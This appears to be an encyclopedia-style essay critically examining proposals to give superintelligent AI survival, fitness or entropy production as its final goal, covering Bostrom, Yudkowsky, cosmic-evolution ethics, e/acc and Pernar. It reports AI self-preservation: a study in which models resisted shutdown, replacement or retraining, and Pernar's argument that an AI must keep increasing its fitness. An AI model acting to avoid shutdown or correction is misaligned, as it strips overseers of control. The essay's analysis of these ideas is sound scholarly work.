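# Survival and evolutionary fitness as a proposed final goal for superintelligent AI

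## What it means to give an AI survival as its final goal

A superintelligence would be an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human at almost every kind of intellectual work. Whoever builds one will determine, on purpose or by accident, what it tries to achieve. Familiar candidates include human happiness, obedience to an owner and the welfare of all sentient beings, but a critic can object that each is merely something somebody happened to like. Several writers have looked to nature for a goal that avoids this objection. Some things lasted and multiplied while others disappeared long before anyone had preferences, so perhaps designers could build a superintelligence that values survival, evolutionary fitness, or whatever natural selection keeps.

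The proposal is about what an AI should want. Much of the research on AI and survival is instead about whether AI systems will resist being switched off while doing other jobs. The two topics are easy to confuse because researchers use the same terms for both.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal, also called a terminal value, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps the agent get something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the difference with someone who wants chocolate and pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person no longer wants the keys but still wants chocolate, and so orders a chocolate pizza.

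His other example has numbers in it. A sister has pneumonia. Her brother assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and he believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of the utility of each outcome times its probability given the action:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Penicillin scores 0.9 and doing nothing scores 0.3, so he gives her the penicillin. The utility function, U, contains only final goals, so the drug does not appear in it. He values penicillin only because of P, his beliefs about what leads to what, and would stop valuing it if he came to believe that it causes pneumonia. Yudkowsky applies the point to evolution. An agent that cared only about its genetic fitness would eat even without a separate goal of eating, though people sometimes suppose it would starve.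 It would eat as a means to fitness, just as a driver opens a car door as a means to getting in.

Survival can occupy either position. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, writes out both cases. An agent with survival as its final goal follows the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × 1[aliveₜ]

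which scores one point for every time step t at which the agent still exists, with the discount factor γ shrinking the points that lie further off. An agent that wants survival only as a means maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × rₜ

where rₜ is whatever reward it earns at step t. This agent stays alive because a dead agent earns nothing more. In most environments, Altman points out, the two can behave in exactly the same way. They part company when the reward is easier to get without the agent. An AI that wants only to cure a disease has reason to step aside for a better researcher, whereas an AI that wants only to survive has no such reason, unless it counts the replacement as itself.

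### Natural selection and fitness

The summary of natural selection that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves by natural selection while three conditions hold:

1. Its members differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
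2. Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

The conditions apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, from molecules before the origin of life to species and ecosystems. They don't require genes, scarcity or combat, though people associate all three with Darwin. Any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents can take the place of genes, including cultural transmission. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, which is natural selection even though nothing is scarce.

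Informally, fitness is how well a type of thing tends to survive and multiply in a given environment. The environment has to be specified because a type can have an advantage in one environment and none in another. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves with the help of an enzyme. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Biologists and philosophers have more exact definitions of fitness, but these disagree, so an AI's designer would have to pick one.

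Persistence differs from fitness in that it means continuing to exist, with or without making copies. A mountain can persist for a hundred million years, but it has no offspring, so Lewontin's conditions do not apply to it. Nor would they apply to a singleton (a single agent that controls the world and faces no serious rival) if it made no varied copies of itself. In ordinary speech, "survival" covers both persistence and fitness, but an AI built for one might do badly at the other.

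Being a product of selection also differs from having fitness as a goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen describes animals as acting on stand-ins for selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, and so avoids a poison that would have killed it. Selection has produced many such stand-ins, and in Heylighen's account no organism combines them into a single measure of fitness. An AI that pursued fitness directly would therefore have a motivation that evolution did not give animals.

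### Why almost any AI might seek survival

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of two theses that bear on the proposal. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could excel at all three and still have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, provided that a superb planner could fail to grasp them, or could grasp them and not care.

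In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky contrasts the thesis with what he calls inevitabilist views. One such view is that any AI, however its designers build it, will end up pursuing only its own survival as a final goal. Designers would then have no choice to make, so there would be no point in proposing survival as the goal. If the thesis holds, survival is one of a vast number of possible final goals, including counting grains of sand, and anyone who proposes it has to argue for it.

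Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to want the same means. The means Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do something to advance that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its existence for its own sake. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sums this up with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

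Most of the confusion around this subject arises because an AI that fights to stay switched on may have survival as its final goal, or may need to stay on to achieve a different goal, such as fetching coffee. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SurvAIval* that fifteen recent models acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of test episodes. They attribute the incentive to the models' objectives, not to a survival instinct. Such results are evidence about survival as a means to other goals, and they don't support the idea that it is the natural final goal of an intelligent system.

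Researchers disagree about how far instrumental convergence extends. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with several final goals might likewise find its continued existence useful but still accept shutdown if staying on would harm people too much. An AI whose only final goal is survival has no other final goal to weigh against staying on. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis is partly true but doubts how much it predicts, since often nobody can rank an agent's options by the power they bring without knowing the agent's final goals.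 He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and a superintelligence is the obvious example.

Heylighen goes further and argues that neither thesis applies to large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, because they take their goals from users, absorb human values along with human knowledge, and have no inner drive to keep themselves going. This is a somewhat convincing explanation of why chatbots rarely behave like sand-counters, although the shutdown tests suggest that a system can resist replacement without any such drive. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which designs are possible, so an argument about what today's training produces does not refute it. Heylighen's argument also raises a problem for the survival proposal. He finds language models reassuring because they do not value survival or growth at the expense of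 others, whereas a designer who made survival the final goal would deliberately give the AI a concern with survival.

### Facts, values and the charge of arbitrariness

The is-ought gap is the claim that no statement of fact alone implies what anyone should do. It goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, notes that it is called "Hume's Law" even though scholars disagree about the passage it comes from. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the weather. The sun is shining and sunlight gives warmth, but "I ought to go outside" follows only with a premise like "it is better to be warm than cold". In the same way, "selection keeps this" leads to "an AI should value this" only with the further premise that what selection keeps is worth valuing. An advocate of survival may well have reasons for that premise, but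 the gap means those reasons cannot come from biology alone.

The arbitrariness objection is that any goal chosen for an AI is one option among many, with no deeper justification. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) makes a version of it against people who want to program an AI with a handful of great moral principles. He complains that none of them asks what happens if the principles are wrong, and that programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. The objection is easily extended to humanity as a whole, since human values are those of one species with one history. Much of survival's appeal as a final goal comes from the hope that it escapes this objection, but critics deny that it does.

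Yudkowsky's own response was to base the AI's goal on what people want, corrected for their mistakes. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without giving him what he wanted. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what humans would want if they knew more and thought better, and would act where those improved wishes agree. He meant this as a starting procedure that the improved wishes could replace, so that a mistake by the programmers need not be permanent. The goal would still come from human minds, which is a drawback for anyone who wants one independent of human taste.

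### What is supposed to survive

A designer who chooses survival as an AI's final goal still has to specify what should survive. It could be the AI itself, its lineage, humanity, or life and evolution in general.

The goal of preserving itself depends on what counts as the AI, which makes it less simple than it sounds. Bostrom observes that software agents could change hardware, copy themselves exactly, swap memories and redesign their personalities, so they might care little about keeping one physical object running. He suggests that continuity of goals could then be a key aspect of survival. This suggestion is circular for an AI whose only final goal is survival, because the goal that has to continue is the goal of surviving.

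An AI's lineage, meaning its copies and successors, is the candidate closest to biological fitness. An AI that valued its lineage might shut itself down to make room for a thousand descendants, while one that valued only itself might treat those descendants as competitors. The designer would also have to decide how much a descendant can change and still count as part of the lineage. Selection acts on variation, so a lineage that keeps evolving will eventually include members quite unlike the founder.

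The goal looks friendlier if humanity is what should survive, but choosing humanity brings back the designer's loyalties, because Lewontin's conditions don't single out any species. Survival alone is also little to ask for humanity. Yudkowsky recalls the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain but care nothing for liberty. The survival of life and evolution in general is a more impartial goal, but it is less comforting because bacteria vary, reproduce and inherit, so a planet with only bacteria on it would fully meet the conditions.

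The survival of genes, individuals and populations can conflict. Lewontin describes gene variants in house mice that reach more than their share of offspring, apparently because the sperm carrying them survive better. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant, and a small population in which a sterility variant takes over can go extinct. An instruction to favour survival would not specify whether an AI should favour the gene, the individual or the population.

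The proposal has taken four main forms. Proponents of cosmic-evolution ethics see a direction in the history of the universe and hold that minds should continue it. Other writers derive the goal of a friendly AI from natural selection. Roko Mijic starts from instrumental convergence and proposes making final goals of the things that nearly every agent finds useful. The fourth form is the argument that rivals will eliminate any AI that aims at something other than its own fitness. The merit of these proposals depends on whether selection favours what is good, whether it rewards cooperation, whether survival is any less arbitrary than other goals, and whether anyone can specify survival precisely enough to build it into an AI.

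## Cosmic evolution as a source of value

Someone who wants a goal with a longer record than human taste could look at what has lasted over the history of the universe, identify what it has in common, and propose that minds should want more of it. Most moral codes are at most a few thousand years old, whereas the universe is nearly 14 billion years old. In that time, particles have joined into atoms, atoms into molecules and, on at least one planet, molecules into cells, animals and societies. Countless other arrangements of matter fell apart. People would not have to give up everything they already care about, since the same history produced their desires for food, safety and company.

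### The Principia Cybernetica argument

One detailed version comes from the Principia Cybernetica Project. Its leading figures, Valentin Turchin, Cliff Joslyn and Heylighen, set out to build a philosophy on evolution and on cybernetics, the study of control, communication and organisation. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values*, first posted in 1993, they look for a primary value from which the others follow. They reject God's will as unscientific, and they also reject the idea that whatever exists is good. But natural selection keeps some states of affairs and discards others, and they read this as an "implicit value". Their argument then goes:

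1. Selection keeps what survives, so survival in the broadest sense is the primary value.
2. Living things also reproduce, so the more general value is fitness, meaning the probability that our genes or memes (ideas and customs that pass from person to person) will still exist in later generations.
3. Competitors keep changing, so whatever stops innovating eventually loses to something that hasn't stopped. Lasting survival therefore takes continual development.
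4. The ultimate good is the continuation of evolution itself.

In practice this means avoiding extinction and evolutionary dead ends while becoming fitter, more intelligent and better organised.

The account covers much of what people already like. On this view, food, safety, sex, curiosity and love feel good because selection removed organisms whose genes did not promote fitness. Happiness would then be a rough sign of fitness, and maximising humanity's fitness would involve much the same things as the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. The two aims can diverge over time. If opioid drugs could make everybody perfectly happy now but not for long, using them would be wrong by evolutionary values. That is a sensible verdict, but a utilitarian who counted the happiness of later generations would reach it too. The aims would still conflict for a population that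 stayed happy indefinitely but had fewer descendants than it could have had, and it is much less obvious that fitness should take priority in that case.

None of the three thinks biology proves their values. In *Science and human values*, a 1991 page on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin repeats an American philosopher's remark that you cannot learn where you want to go by studying a railway timetable, however carefully. Goals follow logically only from other goals. In *Ethics*, another page on the site, Heylighen and Turchin accept this and argue from the consequences of ignoring selection. They say that people whose goals are incompatible with survival will disappear. In their view, no natural law or absolute moral principle forbids suicide, but the world will carry on without those who choose it, and they will soon be forgotten. "If we wish to evade this alternative", they continue,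 we have to do everything we can to maximise survival.

The argument depends on that "if", so it offers only a forecast, and no reason, to people who don't wish to continue. Turchin tries to fill this gap by claiming that human beings have an inborn "will for immortality". An AI has no such inborn wish. Its designer has to decide whether to give it one, and an argument that assumes the wish can't settle that decision. The designer presumably wants to go on living, which is a good reason to build an AI that keeps people alive, but not a reason to build one that values its own survival.

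Being compatible with survival is also different from maximising it. A pianist has to eat and look out for traffic, but need not choose the career with the longest life expectancy. If selection removes only those whose goals are incompatible with survival, an enormous range of goals remains. The conclusion that agents must maximise survival requires a world so competitive that anything short of maximum effort is fatal, and Heylighen and Turchin do not show that we live in one.

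They do warn against copying past evolution. Mice breed fast and die young, which works where death is likely and food is plentiful, while elephants breed slowly and live long, which works where life is safer and resources are limited. Since modern society increasingly resembles the elephants' situation, they conclude that evolutionary theory now favours long life and personal development over large families. They also think the selfishness that once spread genes has become a liability in an interdependent world. This caution is reasonable, but it makes fitness less informative as a value, because being fit could mean living like a mouse or like an elephant, depending on how someone interprets the circumstances.

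### Metasystem transitions and cybernetic immortality

The project's view of progress is based on the metasystem transition. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), Turchin and Joslyn define this as the integration of several systems so that a new level of control emerges. The standard example is the origin of multicellular organisms. Single cells once fed, moved and divided independently. Inside an animal, cells still take in nutrients and divide, but the organism regulates when and where, and it can do things that no cell can, such as hunt. Turchin and Joslyn also treat the appearance of self-copying molecules, intelligence and human society as metasystem transitions. They expect another, in which some people connect their nervous systems directly and form "human super-beings".

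Cybernetic immortality is part of this forecast. In biological evolution, genes last and bodies are experiments, so the death of older bodies makes room for new ones. Cultural evolution experiments within human brains instead, and death destroys most of what a brain has learned. Turchin and Joslyn therefore call the death of a person an evolutionary absurdity. They think a person is a form of organisation that could survive a change of material. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetic Immortality* describes one way this might happen, in which a computer works with someone so closely that it comes to anticipate their every reaction, then carries on when the body dies. The project hopes this prospect will replace the religious afterlife as a source of ultimate values.

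What is meant to survive has changed here from genes to minds. Selection provides no basis for this change, since by the project's own account it did not favor long-lived individuals. Turchin and Joslyn argue that evolution would be more efficient if it kept what people learn, which may be true. But they also lament that people die with hardly any of their ideas carried out, a feeling that many people will share and that doesn't depend on any theory of evolution.

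Turchin and Joslyn expect that probably only a small part of humanity will join, because integration must be voluntary. They expect the rest to live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the integrated part, which will control the universe. They see a conflict between integration, which they consider an evolutionary necessity, and individual freedom, which they consider the source of all creativity. They hope super-beings will preserve free choice just as organisms preserve the working of their cells. Heylighen and Turchin concede elsewhere that the general conflict between parts and wholes remains unresolved, because what is best for a part is usually not best for the whole.

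### Vidal on infinite survival

In *The Beginning and the End*, the philosopher Clément Vidal (2013) extends the project's ethics to cosmic time. He observes that survival is the highest value in evolutionary ethics, which leaves open what should survive and for how long. He answers that the evolutionary process should survive forever.

Vidal insists on an infinite horizon because every shorter one ends in extinction. The Sun will boil the oceans in about a billion years, new stars will eventually stop forming, and after that usable energy will run out. He considers the possibility, which he labels speculation, that intelligent life could escape by producing new universes, which would in turn give rise to intelligent life that produces more. Insisting on infinity still has some consistency as an ethical position. If survival is good because it continues something, it is hard to name a date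 after which continuing stops being good.

Vidal's first set of values comes from thermodynamics. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for doing work, and free energy is the part that can still do work. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed in 1912 that we should not waste free energy, and Robert Freitas proposed in 1979 that all living beings should act to minimise the total entropy of the universe. Vidal likes these principles because they assume nothing about what living things are made of and would apply equally to humans, extraterrestrials and non-biological minds. By these principles, killing is bad because it destroys the organisation of trillions of cells, and burning a library is bad because it destroys a civilisation's knowledge. Vidal also cites the space scientist David Criswell's figures that people in industrial countries use about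 20 kilowatts each, while the Sun sends some four trillion times as much, 81 million gigawatts per human being, into empty space. Ideally, we would put that energy to intelligent work.

Vidal next presents the values of evolution proper as a series of trade-offs: egoism against altruism, stability against adaptability, and exploring against exploiting what one already has. He concedes that knowing how to handle these trade-offs helps an agent adapt "for *any purpose*", so evolutionary values supply means rather than ends. A crime syndicate can benefit from a good balance between exploring and exploiting just as a hospital can. This undercuts the use of fitness as a final goal, although Vidal also calls fitness tautologically good because it implies survival.

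Vidal looks for ends in the direction of development. Individuals tend to widen their concerns as they mature, and societies, he argues, have tended towards less violence and more cooperation. He would have us continue these trends. But history contains many trends, and Vidal himself repeats Steven Pinker's joke that a wise elephant would define evolutionary progress as the lengthening of noses. The number of burnt-out stars has also risen over cosmic time, and nobody concludes that we should increase it further. Vidal has picked out the trends that humane people already approve of. There is nothing wrong with approving of them, but the approval doesn't come from cosmology.

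Vidal defends his approach by arguing that everyone derives "ought" from "is", so the real issue is how to do it well. He contrasts Herbert Spencer's Victorian argument against helping the poor with the inference that we should promote biodiversity because humans need it, and asks who would object to the second. Hardly anyone would, but only because nearly everyone already accepts that humans should have what they need. With that premise stated, the inference is ordinary reasoning from an end to a means, and it does not close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

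Vidal also has doubts about cybernetic immortality. Between 50 and 70 billion cells must die in a human body every day to keep it healthy, and a cell that does not die when it should is a cancer cell. He asks whether immortal individuals would be a cancer in society, if society is like an organism. He is undecided, since people who expected to live for ever might finally care about climate change and the death of the Sun. He ranks personal immortality below the immortality of the evolutionary process, but that process could continue for ever while the creatures in it are miserable. Vidal's preference for less violence would exclude such a future, but infinite continuation alone would not.

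### Advancing evolution on purpose

John Stewart (2008), in *The Evolutionary Manifesto*, turns the same outlook into a programme of action. He argues that large-scale cooperation and evolvability, the ability to discover effective adaptations, help living things in nearly every environment and have therefore tended to increase. Groups of molecular processes formed simple cells, communities of simple cells formed complex ones, and these formed animals, which formed societies. Human families joined into bands, and bands into tribes. Stewart expects the next step to be a single global society that manages the planet's matter, energy and life, including its machines and artificial intelligence. Such a society could deflect an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs.

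Up to now, evolution has worked by trial and error. Stewart believes it will stall beyond a certain point unless intelligent beings set out to advance it, and he calls people who take up this task intentional evolutionaries. They would learn to set aside desires that served past evolution and choose whatever goals best serve its future.

Stewart addresses the is-ought objection more directly than Vidal does. He says he derives his "oughts" from facts and other "oughts". His starting value is a preference for life over death and oblivion, and his factual premise is that life on Earth has no long-term future unless humanity deliberately advances evolution. It follows that anyone with that preference should help advance evolution. This argument has the same structure as the Principia Cybernetica argument, but Stewart states the "if" as a premise that most people would accept.

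Stewart concedes that some people may never accept it. They might say that they value their own life and pleasures above all else and would not care if the universe ended when they died. He replies that they will not become intentional evolutionaries and that a planet full of them will be "an egg that never hatches". This describes the outcome but gives them no reason to mind it. He expects all "sufficiently-developed" sentient beings to favour life over oblivion, but this risks treating agreement as the test of development. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could be extremely capable and still not share the preference.

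The factual premise is also stronger than it first appears. Surviving for a very long time probably requires global coordination and some defence against asteroids, but Stewart also wants life to remake itself continually and "repeatedly sacrifice what it is for what it can become". A civilisation could protect itself carefully and decline to remake itself, and it is not clear that this would mean choosing oblivion.

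In a later restatement, Stewart writes that evolution will continue past a certain point only if it produces a sentient organism that chooses to drive it forward. He offers this as a source of meaning because it gives humanity a part to play. But if evolution can stop because nobody wants it to continue, its direction is not set by the universe alone, and the people making the choice have to decide whether it should continue.

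### Entropy production as nature's goal

Another group of writers looks to physics, rather than biology, for something that nature maximises. Tim Tyler's *God's Utility Function* takes its title and question from Richard Dawkins, who asked what a divine engineer would seem to be maximising in living things. Dawkins answered "DNA survival", while Tyler's answer is entropy production. Organisms seek out concentrated sources of energy, use them to grow and reproduce, and give off degraded waste. Rainforest trees compete to grow tall and reach sunlight first, and humans build fusion reactors to turn still more order into disorder.

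Tyler traces the idea to the mathematician Alfred Lotka in 1922. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) explain in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* that Lotka's proposal was strictly about energy. He proposed that, where alternatives compete, selection favours organisms that push the most useful energy through themselves. The two claims are closely related because using more energy generally produces more entropy. Tyler takes the underlying mechanism from the physicist Roderick Dewar's *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* (2003). In Tyler's account, high-entropy states vastly outnumber low-entropy ones, so a system that changes at random will probably move towards higher entropy. The same reasoning would cover flames and growing crystals, which Tyler regards as primitive relatives of living things. He prefers entropy production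 to Dawkins's answer because it explains roughly the same facts and many others, and he calls it "a genuine universal utility function".

Tyler's essay describes what nature does, whereas effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for faster technological progress, turned a similar idea into a guide to what people should do. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the process by which matter driven by an outside source of energy rearranges itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy. On their view, replication, evolution, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing this. The movement aims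 to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and it has "no particular allegiance" to biological life.

The notes first describe matter converting free energy to entropy but later, in setting out the movement's aims, describe civilisations converting it "to utility". Utility is not a thermodynamic quantity, and people disagree about what has it, so this step relies on a judgement about what is worth having rather than on physics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord also dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, because they think such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. That is a guess about what selection will favour, and the value of the future they describe depends heavily on it.

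In a comment below the notes, a reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. The doctor is right that her nutrients would return to the ecosystem, but this has no bearing on whether to treat her.

### Testing the thermodynamic claim

If maximum entropy production were a law without exceptions, every action would comply with it, including a decision to slow AI down or to leave a forest standing. An AI with the law as its goal would therefore have no reason to choose one action over another. The principle can guide action only if it describes a tendency that people could strengthen or resist, and anyone who proposes it as a goal must then explain why people should strengthen that tendency.

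Suppose a designer skips the explanation and makes entropy production an AI's final goal. Such a goal would at least rank the AI's options. A device that turns P watts of power into heat at an absolute temperature T produces entropy at the rate

dS/dt = P / T

so a 1,000-watt heater in a room at 300 kelvin produces about 3.3 joules per kelvin every second. It does this whether it is warming a hospital ward or an empty shed. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, which means that by this measure the heater counts for ten people. A fire counts for more than either. Even Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution of Life*, who believe that the principle explains how life began, find it ironic that evolved life has gone on to invent the nuclear chain reaction, an enormous producer of entropy that could destroy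 it.

The goal would also need a time horizon. Burning a store of fuel in one night produces much the same total entropy as burning it over a million years. An AI that maximised the current rate of entropy production would therefore burn the fuel immediately, while one that maximised the total might be indifferent to the timing. Tyler notes that organisms plan ahead by storing fat and charging batteries, but he doesn't specify a time horizon for nature's supposed utility function.

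Vidal's thermodynamic values show the difficulty even more clearly. Starting from the same physics, Freitas wants living beings to minimise the universe's entropy, whereas Tyler sees nature as maximising the rate of entropy production. Vidal considers a star shining into empty space a regrettable waste, but an agent that maximised entropy production would count it as a small success. Both attitudes are consistent with the laws of thermodynamics, so those laws cannot be used to determine which is right.

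### The scientific standing of maximum entropy production

The principle is much more contentious than the second law of thermodynamics, with which people often confuse it. The second law states that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, and it leaves open how fast entropy rises. Maximum entropy production is a claim about the rate. In the version that Sawada and colleagues give, a system far from equilibrium may have several possible patterns of behaviour, X₁, X₂ and so on, and the pattern X₀ that becomes stable is the one with the highest rate of entropy production P:

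P(X₀) = max P(Xᵢ)

Water in a pan heated from below, for example, starts to circulate in rolls above a certain temperature difference, and the rolls carry heat upwards faster than still water does. Researchers have also applied the principle to climate with some success. Han and colleagues report that Garth Paltridge obtained roughly the right distribution of temperatures on Earth by assuming that the atmosphere maximises entropy production, and that others have made similar calculations for Mars and Saturn's moon Titan.

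Their own experiment supports a related law. They suspended silver particles in alcohol between two electrodes and applied a high voltage. The particles linked up into chains that conducted electricity and gave off heat. When the team connected two such vials in parallel, usually only one developed a conducting chain, while entropy production in the other fell almost to zero. This is likely because the first chain to form reduces the voltage across both vials, which deprives the other vial of energy. Han and colleagues see this as a physical counterpart of natural selection. They also speculate that the same law drives civilisations to use ever more energy, which is a large extrapolation from this experiment.

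The experiment also exposes an ambiguity about whose entropy production nature is supposed to maximise. The circuit contains a power source of voltage V, a fixed resistor Rₛ and a sample whose resistance R falls as chains form. The sample dissipates

V²R / (R + Rₛ)²

while the whole circuit dissipates

V² / (R + Rₛ).

The sample's entropy production peaks when R equals Rₛ, when the whole circuit's is only half of its maximum. If R falls further, the sample dissipates less while the total keeps rising. An earlier model that Han and colleagues discuss predicts that the system continues past this point, and in their silver experiments most of the heat ends up in the supply circuit. So the self-organised structure does not maximise its own entropy production, and a designer who told an AI to maximise entropy production would have to specify whether that meant the structure's own or the whole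 system's.

The theory behind the principle also has problems. In *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, Bruers (2007) found that near equilibrium Dewar's 2003 derivation leads to minimum entropy production, the opposite of what Tyler needs. A second derivation, from 2005, works only near equilibrium. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) lists further published objections, including that Dewar used two approximations outside the range where they hold. *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014) offers a counterexample based on the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, which physicists use to study how patterns form. Defenders reply that such counterexamples lie outside the principle's scope. Han and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the principle, conclude that it is still heavily debated and not generally accepted, because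 its formulations conflict and precise experiments are scarce.

Even on a friendly reading, the principle offers little help with decisions. Sawada and colleagues stress that it is statistical and applies only to large-scale phenomena over long periods, not to brief or rare events. The creation of the first superintelligence would be an extremely rare event, so the principle would not apply to it.

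### Vidal and Heylighen's second thoughts

Vidal and Heylighen, two of the writers who did most to develop cosmic-evolution ethics, have become more cautious about it in later work. In *Ethics and Complexity*, they want an ethics that covers artificial agents and organisations as well as people, but they doubt that physics can supply one. They argue that physical theories do not deal with agents that have goals, so physics "will always remain an insufficient source of inspiration for ethics". This argument counts against e/acc and the more ambitious uses of Vidal's own thermodynamic values.

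They argue that evolution can explain where moral instincts come from, but that this explanation does not tell anyone how to act. Old adaptations suited old environments and may not suit future ones. A trend towards greater complexity and adaptivity might be a better guide to the future, though they acknowledge that biologists still dispute whether such a trend exists.

Vidal and Heylighen do not think the is-ought gap is fatal, and they compare it to the problem of induction. No number of past observations can prove a general law, but science has made progress anyway, and perhaps ethics can too. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a scientist who generalises badly will sooner or later make a false prediction, whereas it is unclear what would expose a bad moral generalisation. Vidal and Heylighen raise this question themselves when they discuss keeping whichever moral rules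 work best and ask what "working best" means. Defining it as survival would assume the value in dispute.

Their other reply is that moral laws, like scientific models, are human constructions, so nobody needs to find them in nature. They recommend evolution pragmatically, as a source of ideas to use wherever it solves an ethical problem better than the alternatives. This position is sensible, but it gives up the independence from human choice that made cosmic evolution attractive as a source of goals for an AI. They also criticise ethical theories that assume a fixed measure of benefit, or "utility function", because goals can become irrelevant while an agent is still pursuing them. An AI with evolutionary fitness as its permanent final goal would be open to the same criticism.

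## Deriving a friendly AI's goal from natural selection

The writers on cosmic evolution were mostly concerned with how people should live. The most explicit attempt to turn their outlook into a goal for an AI is Stefan Pernar's *Benevolence*, a short paper he circulated on a mailing list for researchers in artificial general intelligence. It is undated but cites a book from 2006. Pernar, who worked in a corporate security office at Siemens in Beijing, wanted to write the "super goal" of a friendly AI, meaning the final goal of a self-improving AI that would be good for humanity.

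Pernar starts from the observation that everyone wants their life to improve, but people disagree about what counts as an improvement, and in a shared world they can't all have their way. They have fought many wars over such differences. An AI with a badly chosen goal could become a weapon in these conflicts, so he looks for a universal definition of goodness rather than one side's.

### "Good is what is left"

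Pernar's first example is food. He says people find overeating pleasant because those who didn't eat heavily when they could starved in the winter after a bad harvest. On this view food isn't good in itself, and he concludes that what we call good is simply "what is left" after natural selection.

Pernar extends this from taste to morality using Turchin's metasystem transitions, in which evolution keeps adding new levels of control. Turchin's levels for the mind are, from lowest to highest, movement, reflexes, learning by association, human thinking, and culture, which controls thinking. Pernar inserts imagination below thinking and replaces culture with the broader category of beliefs, because ideologies, scientific findings, biases and misunderstandings also influence what people think. He then treats beliefs as another product of evolution, subject to selection.

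He argues that the content of beliefs is arbitrary. Somebody born in another century or country would have held different beliefs, so humans seem to inherit an ability to believe almost anything. Selection eliminates unfit beliefs, so he concludes that everyone's ideas of right and wrong are just the ones that have not gone extinct yet.

This is a reasonable account of where some preferences come from, but it doesn't define goodness. A dentist can accept the evolutionary explanation of a sweet tooth and still advise against sugar. The argument from birthplace is also weak. People born in different centuries have held different beliefs about what causes cholera, but some of those beliefs were true and others false. If moral beliefs are arbitrary, then so is the belief that goodness is whatever survives.

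Pernar himself acknowledges another difficulty, that nobody can tell in advance what is fit. Humans may turn out to be less fit than cockroaches if, in a nuclear war, tolerance for radiation matters more than thumbs and a large brain. He says that until selection has acted, any claim that one advanced belief is better than another is speculation. But selection never ends, so an AI choosing between two plans today would have no final result to consult and would need its own forecast of what will survive.

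### From fitness to computing hardware

This leads Pernar to his main conclusion about AI, that a self-improving AI would have to concern itself with becoming ever fitter, because any AI that didn't would eventually be replaced by one that did.

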